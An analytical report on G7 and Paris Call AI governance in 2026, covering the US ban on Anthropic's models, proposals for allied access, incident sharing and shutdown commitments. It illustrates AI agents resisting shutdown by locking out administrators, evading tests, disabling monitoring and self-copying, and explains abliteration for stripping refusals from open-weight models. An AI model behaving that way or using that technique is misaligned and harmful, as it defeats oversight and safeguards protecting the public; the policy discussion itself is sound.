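The G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains, a French resort on Lake Geneva, from 15 to 17 June 2026. They unanimously adopted nine statements, which Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, listed at his closing press conference. The subjects ranged from Ukraine to cancer and children's safety online, but none of the statements was devoted to AI. The leaders addressed frontier models in one paragraph of a statement on economic growth, and discussed them with the heads of AI companies over a lunch that lasted more than two hours.

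Three days before the summit opened, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, to stop foreigners from using its two most capable models. The ban applied to citizens of every other G7 country. It shaped most of the talk about AI at Évian, but the leaders did not mention it in their paragraph on frontier models.

### One paragraph in a statement on growth

The paragraph closes the section on the world economy in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector, while considering its effects on productivity and labour markets. Financial supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies are to take part. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group, which works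 on the security of the financial system, to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate". The leaders encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and other bodies in existing G7 groups.

This is weaker than the news coverage suggested. Reuters, in a report carried by techpartner.news, said the leaders had tasked officials with "assessing" the effects of frontier models. An assessment ends in findings that others can read and dispute, whereas officials can "further discuss" a subject for years. The leaders set no deadline, asked for no report and named no specific danger, such as cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control.

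The choice of finance officials is easier to defend than the verb. Banks depend on one another's systems, so an attacker who uses a model to find flaws quickly could do damage well beyond the first bank. Cybersecurity experts feared that Mythos, one of the two Anthropic models, could be used this way. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that no European bank had yet been able to use Mythos. European banks therefore could not use it to look for flaws in their own systems before attackers did.

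Elsewhere in the statement, the leaders called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions" on energy and other commodities. The United States agreed to this sentence, which was not a rebuke to Washington over the Anthropic dispute.

Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, argues that although digital commitments were a smaller share of the total at Évian than at earlier summits, their substance made up for it. The growth statement hardly supports that. Bitter also quotes the leaders as agreeing to "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models, which would be a more useful promise. But those words are not in the growth statement, and Bitter does not say which other text they come from. They may apply only to a narrower subject, such as the protection of minors.

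### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and the company offered it mainly to approved organisations. Fable 5 was for the general public, with safeguards to stop customers from using it for hacking.

On Friday 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5.21pm and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

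Lutnick used export controls in a new way. A customer who uses a model online receives only its answers, while the model stays on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated this kind of remote access to software as outside export controls, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but he applied the licence requirement to foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

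Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, later told a congressional committee that other government agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

### The American case

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A hostile service with a working jailbreak could use a publicly sold product to search for flaws in American software.

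Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company argued that no developer could release anything if the government recalled every model with a weakness of this size. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed it in an open letter.

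The government's position was stronger than that one jailbreak suggested. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and thought someone would probably eventually find one that worked on almost any request. A government that waits for proof of harm may therefore act only after a hostile intelligence service has what it wants. Even Mayer Brown, which doubted the legal basis, accepted that the public record supported the worry about foreign military intelligence.

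Washington also had a reason for refusing exceptions. If the United States had exempted Britain, a Russian intelligence service could have set up a company in London and applied as a British customer. A US official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026).

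But the same service could have used the models through a company set up in Delaware, because the order didn't restrict American customers. The jailbreak works equally well for anyone, so nationality is a crude test. The order mattered so much to allies because it excluded British hospitals as well as Chinese intelligence officers.

### How "trusted partners" would work

The British government spent the weekend before the summit lobbying the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump put the chances at zero, according to a Telegraph report cited by The Next Web. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that other US officials suggested any relaxation would more likely apply to the whole world than to one ally.

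At the summit's opening dinner, delegates from several countries tried a different approach with Lutnick, discussing whether a limited number of "trusted partners" could use the American models despite the ban. Diplomats told Rose and colleagues that the partners could be countries or companies. The governments did not publish a plan for how this would work.

If the partners were countries, the United States would exempt everyone in, say, France or Japan. This would be generous and simple to announce, but Anthropic would have to check where millions of customers were from, and the Delaware problem would recur in every exempted country. If the partners were companies, American officials would approve named organisations, such as a bank or an electricity grid operator, and could insist that each one control which employees used the model. This would be much safer, but it would let Washington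 decide which European firms had the best defensive tools, and a small firm would have little hope of getting on the list.

France was the most visible supporter. Macron planned to press for European access and led talks on using trusted partners to provide it, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The EU wanted Mythos to study its implications. Britain had asked for its own exemption before the idea surfaced. The reports do not give the positions of Germany, Italy or Japan.

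The phrase "trusted partners" already had another meaning in Washington. Ten days before the order to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The government could then choose "trusted partners" to receive early access as well, as WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Later news about this American programme is easy to confuse with news about the idea at Évian, which was to give allies a way round a ban.

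### Lunch with the AI companies

On the last day of the summit, the leaders met 11 chief executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral. Mensch told Politico (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026) that the suspension was never "addressed head-on". The participants approached it through a safer subject, how supply chains depend on one another, and returned several times to China as a shared concern.

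At the press conference afterwards, Macron argued that all the countries wanted innovation, data centres and the gains AI could bring to productivity and health, but that politicians and business leaders could not go on ignoring its effects on democracy and society. He wanted international regulation, which for frontier models meant keeping them away from authoritarian regimes and from people who could threaten cybersecurity. He then warned that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies", an apparent reference to the American order, which he did not mention in that sentence.

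He proposed a platform on which a group of democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about cybersecurity threats. The idea is attractive because allies that trust one another's tests and safeguards have less reason to cut each other off. Macron also argued for wider access to Mythos, saying that European governments need strong tools to defend energy, water and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*.

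But common testing would not have prevented the June dispute. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters, in the report that Dawn carried, that the government had approved the release. Lutnick stopped it three days later anyway. To protect allies from another sudden cut-off, a G7 agreement would need a rule on when and with how much notice a government may withdraw a model, but Macron did not propose one.

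Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. She praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, then argued that shared access benefited both sides. Europeans and Americans use each other's technology, she said, and their financial systems are interconnected. The National (2026) reported that she also said the two had "complementary strengths", with the United States building frontier models and the EU becoming a leading market for AI in industry.

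Her point about finance is the one most likely to persuade a US security official. If attackers bring down a large bank in Frankfurt, American banks waiting for its payments suffer too, so the United States benefits if the German bank can find its flaws first. The size of the European market gives Anthropic a reason to want the ban lifted, but it does not address worries about Chinese or Russian spies.

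Amodei and Hassabis asked for a US-led coalition. Amodei wanted the countries to coordinate restrictions on selling chips to China and agree on common rules for who could use the strongest models (Quartz, 2026). Canada supported the coalition, but the lunch produced no binding commitments, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026).

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that the United States would lead the work on standards and that standards could help secure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). On this view, allies that accepted American-led standards could expect steadier access. Mensch saw a danger in this, telling Politico that whoever owns the standards can become "unassailable" in other countries' markets. He had his own reasons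 to object, since he runs a European competitor to the American developers, but a government buying AI for its hospitals would also have reason to worry.

Trump called the meeting excellent. He said AI was "both great and could be bad", and that the United States was ahead of China. He had little sympathy for the allies' dependence on American models. In an interview quoted in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), he said the problem was that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot", and that Europeans were losing their way as entrepreneurs. The remark reflects a real weakness in the allies' position, since they were asking for a share in technology that few of their own companies could build.

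Macron told reporters that the participants had agreed on the platform and that ministers would complete the work in September. The growth statement does not mention the platform, and Macron's account is weaker evidence of an agreement than text negotiated by all the leaders would be. Macron and Lehane also gave different impressions of who would be in charge.

### What became of the scheme

Macron expected progress on wider access within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The first step came on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. His letter allowed the company to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to "certain trusted partners" on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The ban on Fable 5 remained in place.

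The list used the company version of the idea but left out the allies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that every organisation on it was American. A French engineer could use Mythos 5 at an approved American company but not at a French bank. Lutnick could have added foreign banks to the same list, so the obstacle was political rather than technical.

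Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the ban if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

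The main reason for a G7 exemption was gone because the ban had ended. But not every ally gained access to Mythos. Anthropic still chose who could use it through Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems, and planned to add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The European Commission was still negotiating for access in early July, but could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

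By August the US administration had a framework for reviewing new models but no plans to publish it, and the framework reportedly excluded open-weight models made by US companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Companies were keen to become trusted partners and see models before the public did, but they did not understand how the programme worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. With the rules unclear even to American companies, foreign ministries such as Italy's and Japan's had little to plan around.

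By early December there was no public sign of a G7 scheme with members, rules or a way to apply. The allies regained access to Fable 5 because Washington settled its dispute with Anthropic, but they had gained no right to keep that access.

### When an ally controls the switch

Governments usually use export controls to keep technology from adversaries while still letting allies buy it. In June, allies lost access too, including people who defended allied networks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted by the loss".

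Such a model helps defenders as well as attackers. A water company that loses access to it for three weeks will repair its software more slowly, while criminals with a different model can go on looking for flaws. Keeping a model from an ally may therefore reduce the risk that a hostile service reaches it through that country, but increase the risk that criminals exploit flaws the ally has not yet repaired.

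Even with the models restored, a cautious electricity company will hesitate to build its defences around a tool that a foreign minister can withdraw at short notice. Some European lawmakers called the American power to do this a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. In Britain, companies including BAE Systems and Babcock announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

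RUSI doubts that such projects can bring full independence. It also warns that restrictions may push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which users run on their own computers and Washington cannot switch off. The risk to American influence became more concrete in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. An export ban does less for security when a rival's model is nearly as good, and Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

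The allies kept working with Washington. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals for AI. They wanted both American technology and a way to manage without it. Pursuing both is expensive but reasonable, because they had just gone three weeks without their American supplier.

Access also matters to governments that want to test models rather than use them. At some point the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release. It dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Telegraph report. Developers were again free to share their models with the institute, which had helped test Fable 5 before its June launch, but the decision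 did not require them to.

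## The digital ministers' chair's statement of October 2026

The leaders at Évian had left further discussion of frontier models to finance officials. Four months later, on 20 October 2026, the G7's digital and technology ministers returned to the subject in an online meeting that followed up both the summit and their own meeting in May. France, as chair, then issued a statement on AI security. It named loss of control as a possible result of frontier models' behaviour, which the ministers had not done in their May declaration. It also raised the possibility of a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on these models, but did not commit any government to creating one.

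春夏冬 worked from the Japanese communications ministry's provisional translation of the statement, so the English or French original may differ in its exact verbs.

### Two subjects and two guest lists

The French minister for AI and digital affairs hosted the meeting. All seven G7 countries, the EU and the OECD discussed AI security. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only for the second subject, the protection of young people online.

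The smaller group for AI security is consistent with the chair's statement that the G7 has a "unique role" as a place where like-minded governments can coordinate on frontier models. But the group left out South Korea, which hosted the 2024 summit on AI safety.

The talks on young people produced no chair's statement. The ministers had already agreed on seven principles on that subject in May, including age checks, parental controls and designing services to be safe from the start. France proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on online risks to young people, and the governments planned further talks on launching it.

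### Loss of control joins the list

France began the statement with what AI could do for productivity, public services, science and medicine, much as the ministers had in May. It then divided the risks of frontier models into two groups. The first was cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The second was misuse by malicious actors to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. This second group did not include nuclear weapons or explosives, which had also been absent in May.

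The statement treats unintended behaviour as a possible route to loss of control, which is much less common. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to cut its cloud computing bill, and the agent deletes the backups. This is an expensive mistake, but an administrator can still switch the agent off. If the agent also removes the administrator's access because a shutdown would leave its task unfinished, the company has begun to lose control of it. Governments that accept this connection have a reason to care about minor misbehaviour in tests, even when it does no damage.

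France used "frontier AI models" to cover AI systems as well as the models inside them. The wider definition is sensible because an evaluator who only asks a model written questions may miss what it does once a developer connects it to email, a code repository and a company's payment software.

Although the ministers named loss of control, they discussed how to manage models that companies would continue to build, and did not move towards halting development. In Japan, Communist members of parliament had asked their government to urge other countries to pause or ban the most advanced AI, but as 春夏冬 points out, the G7 discussion did not start from that position.

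### Why France issued the text in its own name

The May declaration was a joint text that opened with "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers". The October text was a chair's statement, which the other members do not have to endorse phrase by phrase. 春夏冬 gives no reason for the change and reports no objection from any member.

The digital ministers also met online on 1 December 2023, according to the G7 Research Group's *G7/8 Digital Ministers Meetings*, and endorsed the Hiroshima framework together that day. The online format therefore does not explain why the October 2026 statement came from the chair alone. France was not the first chair to issue its own digital text, since the same list includes a British presidency statement from November 2021.

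Disagreement is a possible explanation, particularly as the United States had resisted French aims on energy in May. The mention of loss of control fits this explanation, because France could include it without getting every government to accept the wording. But the ministers may have become more worried about the risk over the summer, or may not have wanted to spend weeks negotiating a text after a short meeting. There is no good way to choose between these explanations without an account from someone involved.

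The statement attributed some points to the ministers or members and others only to the French presidency. It reported that the ministers discussed measures for developers and that the members explored ways to coordinate. But it said the French presidency "recognised" that companies develop and deploy frontier models across borders, and that the opportunities and risks are therefore "inherently global". This is a milder version of the "global common good" idea, which did not appear in the May declaration.

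A government can therefore cite the statement as evidence that the G7 discussed loss of control, but not as proof that the United States or any other member accepted France's description of the risk.

### Measures before a model's release

The ministers discussed steps that developers could take to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. France specified that this included the time before a developer deploys a model or puts it on the market. A model that helps attackers may do most of its harm after release, but one that behaves in unintended ways can do harm earlier, while the developer's staff use it internally.

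These were measures developers "could" take, and 春夏冬 does not report a list of them. The ministers did not set a minimum test or a level of danger at which a company should hold back a model.

France also wrote that the discussion had revealed converging approaches among the members' jurisdictions. This is true at a fairly general level. The EU's AI law requires developers of the most capable general models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and Trump's June executive order invited American developers to show the government their strongest models before release. EU and American officials now both expect someone to examine a model before customers get it. But a European developer can be fined for refusing, while the American review is voluntary. Similar views on what to test still leave open what happens when a company won't cooperate or a model fails.

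For practical work, the statement favoured existing bodies over a new institution. National agencies would cooperate voluntarily with developers and independent experts, and could draw on:

- the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science;
- standards bodies, particularly ISO and IEC, which work worldwide, and ETSI, CEN and CENELEC, which are European;
- the OECD's working party on AI governance;
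- the Hiroshima reporting framework.

This is quicker than founding an organisation, but these bodies have different memberships and purposes. China takes part in ISO, for example, so the G7 cannot use it as a private forum for like-minded countries. The G7 could reasonably use ISO to agree on how to document a test, but not to discuss a weakness that a hostile intelligence service could exploit.

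春夏冬 sees this choice as good for Japan. Countries would have competed to design and lead a new institution. Instead, Japan could bring in the Hiroshima process, which it already helps to run, without changing it. Hisayuki Fujii, the Japanese communications minister, told the meeting that the process should respond quickly to new risks and technical advances. He offered cooperation on risk assessment and information sharing, and wanted to use the Friends Group to spread the G7's values. By August the group had 70 members, including the EU.

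The response from organisations was more modest. By 2 October, answers from 31 organisations, seven of them Japanese, had been published under the OECD's revised framework. 春夏冬 compares this with the 19 that answered in April 2025, also including seven from Japan. But the first round eventually reached 25 reports, so the increase is smaller than that comparison suggests. By the end of May, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new version, so many of them were either late or had not followed through.

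### Sharing information about incidents

The statement called for G7 members to take a coordinated and converging approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about the risks and incidents involving frontier models. This went further than the May declaration, which had no plan for sharing such information, but the statement set out no procedure for doing so.

A common approach would have to begin by defining an incident. If Japan reported only cases where an AI system had hurt someone, while Britain also reported systems that tried to avoid monitoring and failed, it would be hard to tell from their figures which country had the bigger problem. Reports of near misses may be more useful than reports of harm, since they give other governments time to look for the same behaviour in models their own companies use.

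Governments would also have to decide how much detail to share. If an agency learns that a model has found a flaw in hospital software, it needs to warn its counterparts before criminals find the flaw too. But the warning may contain enough information to exploit the flaw, and each recipient increases the chance of a leak. Developers also worry that a confidential report to one government will reach a competitor through another.

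The published Hiroshima reports do not help much with this. A government facing a fast-moving incident needs to know whom to call in the other capitals and needs an answer that day. 春夏冬 reports no contact network, deadline for warnings or common definition in the statement, and no particular incident that the ministers had in mind.

### A group to connect four channels

The high-level group was one of several options for improving coordination. It would help the relevant G7 tracks work together, including when a serious, fast-moving development in frontier AI affects several of them at once.

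The Japanese report calls the group "specialist" in the headline but "dedicated" where it follows the statement's wording most closely. A specialist group could be a panel of scientists who assess risks, whereas a dedicated group is one set up for a particular purpose. This group's purpose was to connect parts of government, so senior officials would be more natural members than independent scientists. The statement did not specify who would sit on it, how often it would meet or whether it could make decisions.

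In a footnote, France listed the four existing channels that a stronger system could build on:

| Channel | Who takes part, or where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Composition not given |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies and centres |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber specialists from financial authorities, including finance ministries and central banks; part of the finance track |
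| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Part of the foreign ministers' track |

*Source: 春夏冬*

A single event could involve all four channels. For example, a new model might find a flaw in software that banks across the G7 use, and a hostile state might start exploiting it. Cybersecurity agencies would examine the flaw, financial authorities would warn the banks, and digital ministries would probably speak to the model's developer. Diplomats would deal with the hostile state. Each channel could do its part well and still act on old information from the others. A high-level group could give them all the same account of the event and decide who should speak to whom.

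The argument against a group of senior officials is that it can also slow things down. A cybersecurity agency that finds a flaw should not have to wait for a meeting before warning a bank. The group would be most useful for questions that no single channel can settle, such as whether several governments should ask a developer to withdraw a model.

None of the four listed channels specialises in chemical, biological or radiological weapons, although France had named all three. None specialises in export controls either, which the US commerce secretary had used in June to cut allies off from Anthropic's models. If the group drew its members only from these channels, it could have ended up discussing a sudden loss of access without the officials responsible for export controls.

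Even within one government, it isn't obvious who should attend. 春夏冬 argues that Japan's communications ministry covers only part of the subject, so the country's ministries would need to agree on an arrangement beforehand if Japan wanted to influence the group from the start.

### Canada's idea for a stability board

A month before the meeting, Canada had suggested a more ambitious plan. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to G7 counterparts on 22 September about an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). He had also raised AI safety with other G20 countries.

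The model was the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for dangers in the world's financial system and recommend rules. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, once chaired it. An OpenAI official told reporters that Carney had already made the comparison at the Évian lunch, where leaders and companies discussed a forum for common AI standards, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*.

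The comparison has some merit. The financial board cannot make binding law either, but its members include the authorities that can apply its recommendations at home. Testing frontier models would also require technical staff, computing power and access to unreleased models. Developers would provide that access voluntarily unless governments required it.

Solomon's board would examine models and could find a dangerous ability before release. The group in the October statement would help officials coordinate, which would be more useful once several governments had to respond to such an ability. 春夏冬 does not mention the Canadian proposal, so it is unclear whether the ministers discussed it on 20 October. In any case, founding a new body would have fit poorly with the statement's preference for existing ones.

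### Whether the group existed by December

The governments had not decided to create the high-level group when 春夏冬 described it on 22 October. French and Japanese officials discussed AI security and the protection of young people again in Tokyo on 5 November, at their first bilateral talks on digital policy in almost two years, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026). The talks, which were not a meeting of the proposed group, also covered mobile networks and quantum technology.

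On 10 November Barrot was still asking for a new form of G7 coordination on AI that included foreign ministers. He would have had less reason to ask if a group had already been linking the foreign ministers' track to the others. The Japanese summary of the declaration published the next day mentions no such group. But governments can set up a group of officials without announcing it, and it is unclear whether they had done so by early December.

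## The Paris Call for AI safety and security, signed as the ministers met

On 9 November 2026, as the G7 foreign ministers began their two-day meeting, Emmanuel Macron held a separate meeting on AI at the Élysée, the presidential palace in Paris. It produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a voluntary declaration on frontier models that government leaders and the heads of AI companies signed together. The declaration is not a G7 text, though four G7 governments signed it, along with five states outside the group.

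The foreign ministers' declaration, published two days later, has a short AI passage that addresses misuse and commits the ministers to more talks. The Call is much longer and also covers loss of control. Some of its signatories made specific promises, such as building a way to shut their models down. The United States agreed only to the declaration, the weaker of the two, so references to what governments "agreed in Paris" need to specify the text.

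### The meeting at the Élysée

Macron had invited practitioners, researchers and industrialists as part of an initiative called Global Tech Thinkers, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). About 50 people took part, some in Paris and some by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Microsoft president Brad Smith and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent among the participants. The Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation, opened the same day.

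Macron wrote on X that he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities: independent and public assessment of the risks of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. "Everyone" was an exaggeration, since the United States did not sign, although Bessent took part.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken* (2026), a German news agency report, describes Macron as pressing for AI regulation. The signatories did agree on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", but no government promised to pass a law.

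The Paris Call describes itself as a continuation of earlier work, including the Hiroshima AI Process, the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and the AI meeting at Évian. It also cites the UN Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September. The Call builds partly on the G7's work, but the G7 as a group is not responsible for it.

The French title on the Élysée website uses one word, *sécurité*, which can mean either safety or security. The call is separate from the similarly named Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a 2018 declaration on hacking and other online threats.

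### A shared framework for testing models

The signatories "are committed to establishing" a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, according to the full text on Government.nl. They want it to be based on technical standards and tests that keep pace with the models.

They singled out dangerous misuse, including in cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and the risks of growing autonomy or misalignment, including loss of control. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Autonomy can cause harm even without misalignment, because an agent working alone for 12 hours can do a lot of damage through an ordinary mistake before anyone checks its work. Misalignment also makes testing harder, because testers learn very little from a clean result if the model behaves well only when it detects a test. A framework designed only to address misuse would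 probably miss this problem, since its tests would measure how much the model can help a criminal.

The signatories also "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which "could" hold benchmarks, stress-test results and red-teaming protocols (instructions for testers who act as attackers). This is one of the more useful promises in the Call, particularly for countries with few specialists of their own. But the signatories did not define "sensitive". Developers can safely publish results showing that a model failed to help with a nerve agent but may have to withhold results showing that it succeeded, so the repository could make models look safer than they are.

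The signatories "committed" to a framework, but they set no date or budget for it and assigned nobody to draft it. If there is still no framework in 2028, it will be hard to say which of the nine governments and nine companies failed to keep its commitment. They wrote the details in the conditional, saying that standards "would" support the framework. They also "recognize" the role that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science can play, but give it no new task.

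### What developers promised

The Call's toughest sentence commits the signatories to "ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that the competent national authorities have set or recognised. The authorities are to oversee compliance throughout a model's life, and independent outsiders are to carry out evaluations.

How much this promise binds companies depends on whether an authority has set a standard. The EU's AI law gives officials rules to enforce, but in the United States, where Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are based, the government's review of new models is voluntary. The signatories also didn't settle which country's authority counts when a company trains a model in California and sells it in Oslo. OpenAI's promise could mean that it will meet the standards of every country where it operates, or only that it will obey the rules that already apply to it.

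Frontier developers also "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". They attached no qualifier to this promise, but did not specify when or to whom they would disclose. They qualified their promise on outside testing much more heavily. They will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate", and consistently with existing practices. A company that turned evaluators away could defend itself with any of these phrases. Macron's "independent and public" assessment is much stronger than what the companies signed.

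The promise on shutdown is better. Developers commit to building fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, both during training and when their own staff use them. A switch that worked only on the public service could not stop a model that misbehaved before its release.

However, the developers did not agree on when to use the switch. A company could install an excellent one, see a model disable its own monitoring, and keep the model running without breaking this promise.

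On internal governance, developers "recognize the importance" of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring for new capabilities, internal red-teaming, and reporting lines that protect their researchers. The sentence contains the word "must", but only after "recognize", so it is closer to an opinion about good management than to a promise. The developers are also "committed to working on" a clear governance structure with independent oversight, a promise that a company could keep for years without finishing the work.

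The governments were just as cautious about liability. They "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. If criminals in one country used a French company's model to disable a hospital in Norway, the hospital might not know whether it could sue the developer, or in which country. The governments want to protect the people harmed and give AI companies legal certainty. They did not choose between making developers pay and exempting them, though either would provide that certainty.

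### Removed safeguards in open-weight models

Developers "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove or bypass a model's safeguards, and they name one technique, abliteration. It requires access to the model's weights, so users can apply it to open-weight models.

The user gives the model two sets of requests, one that it refuses and one that it answers, and records the activity inside the model each time. The average difference between the two recordings is a pattern associated with refusing. The user then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. The altered model keeps most of its knowledge and skill but rarely refuses a request. This takes far less computing power than training a model.

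A shutdown mechanism does not help here, because the developer does not control the user's copy. The developer can do more before release, such as removing the safeguards itself, testing what the model then does, and keeping the weights private if the results are bad. The developers in Paris did not promise to do this, but they recognised the importance of addressing the risk "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development" for research, innovation and safety.

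Some signatories have a direct interest in this wording. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing open-weight models, and Mistral has released many of its own. Their acknowledgement is credible because it concerns a weakness of the models they promote. Their interest may also explain why the Call contains no limit on what developers can publish.

### Warnings and whistleblowers

Governments, researchers and developers are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They call rapid alert systems "essential", but the more detailed wording that follows is weaker. They "recognize the value" of classifying incidents consistently and of sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm.

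An AI control incident might be an agent copying itself to a server its operator had not approved. Repeated failed attempts would be an early sign. The signatories want governments and companies to share information about both, within each group and between the two. Sharing between companies could be the fastest, because a developer that finds a dangerous behaviour in its own model can tell a competitor the same day what to look for.

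The signatories recognise only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A government could explore a new mechanism, decide against it and still have done everything it said it would.

It is also unclear whether a "cyber incident" has to involve AI. France had recently accused Iran of an October cyberattack that defrosted refrigerators at about 700 retail sites, spoiling food and causing equipment fires, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The magazine does not link the attack to AI. Most people would consider the attack serious, but if the alert system covered only attacks that used an AI model, investigators would have to establish that one was used before a warning could go out, and by then it would no longer be an early warning.

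Governments make a firmer promise to whistleblowers. They "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Anyone can easily check this by asking the Norwegian or Japanese government, for example, where its channel is. Protecting the people who use the channels is harder, because a government needs employment law to stop a company from dismissing someone. British law can do little for an engineer at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, though it would do more for one in the company's London office.

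### Who signed

The lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It dates all the signatures to 9 November, so the three may have signed late that day, or the Canadians may have missed them. Stanciuc still counted six on the evening of 10 November. The six include only two G7 governments, Canada and France, while the Dutch list includes four.

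The nine companies on the Dutch list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and neither government explains the difference. Google and Meta are on neither list, and China did not sign.

The wording also changed slightly. The Canadian copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the French and Dutch copies add "and verification". The addition could have been important, because verification in arms control means checking that the other parties keep their promises, but the word does not appear in the signatories' commitments.

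The Canadian government described the Call as open to new endorsements, so the Dutch list may not be final.

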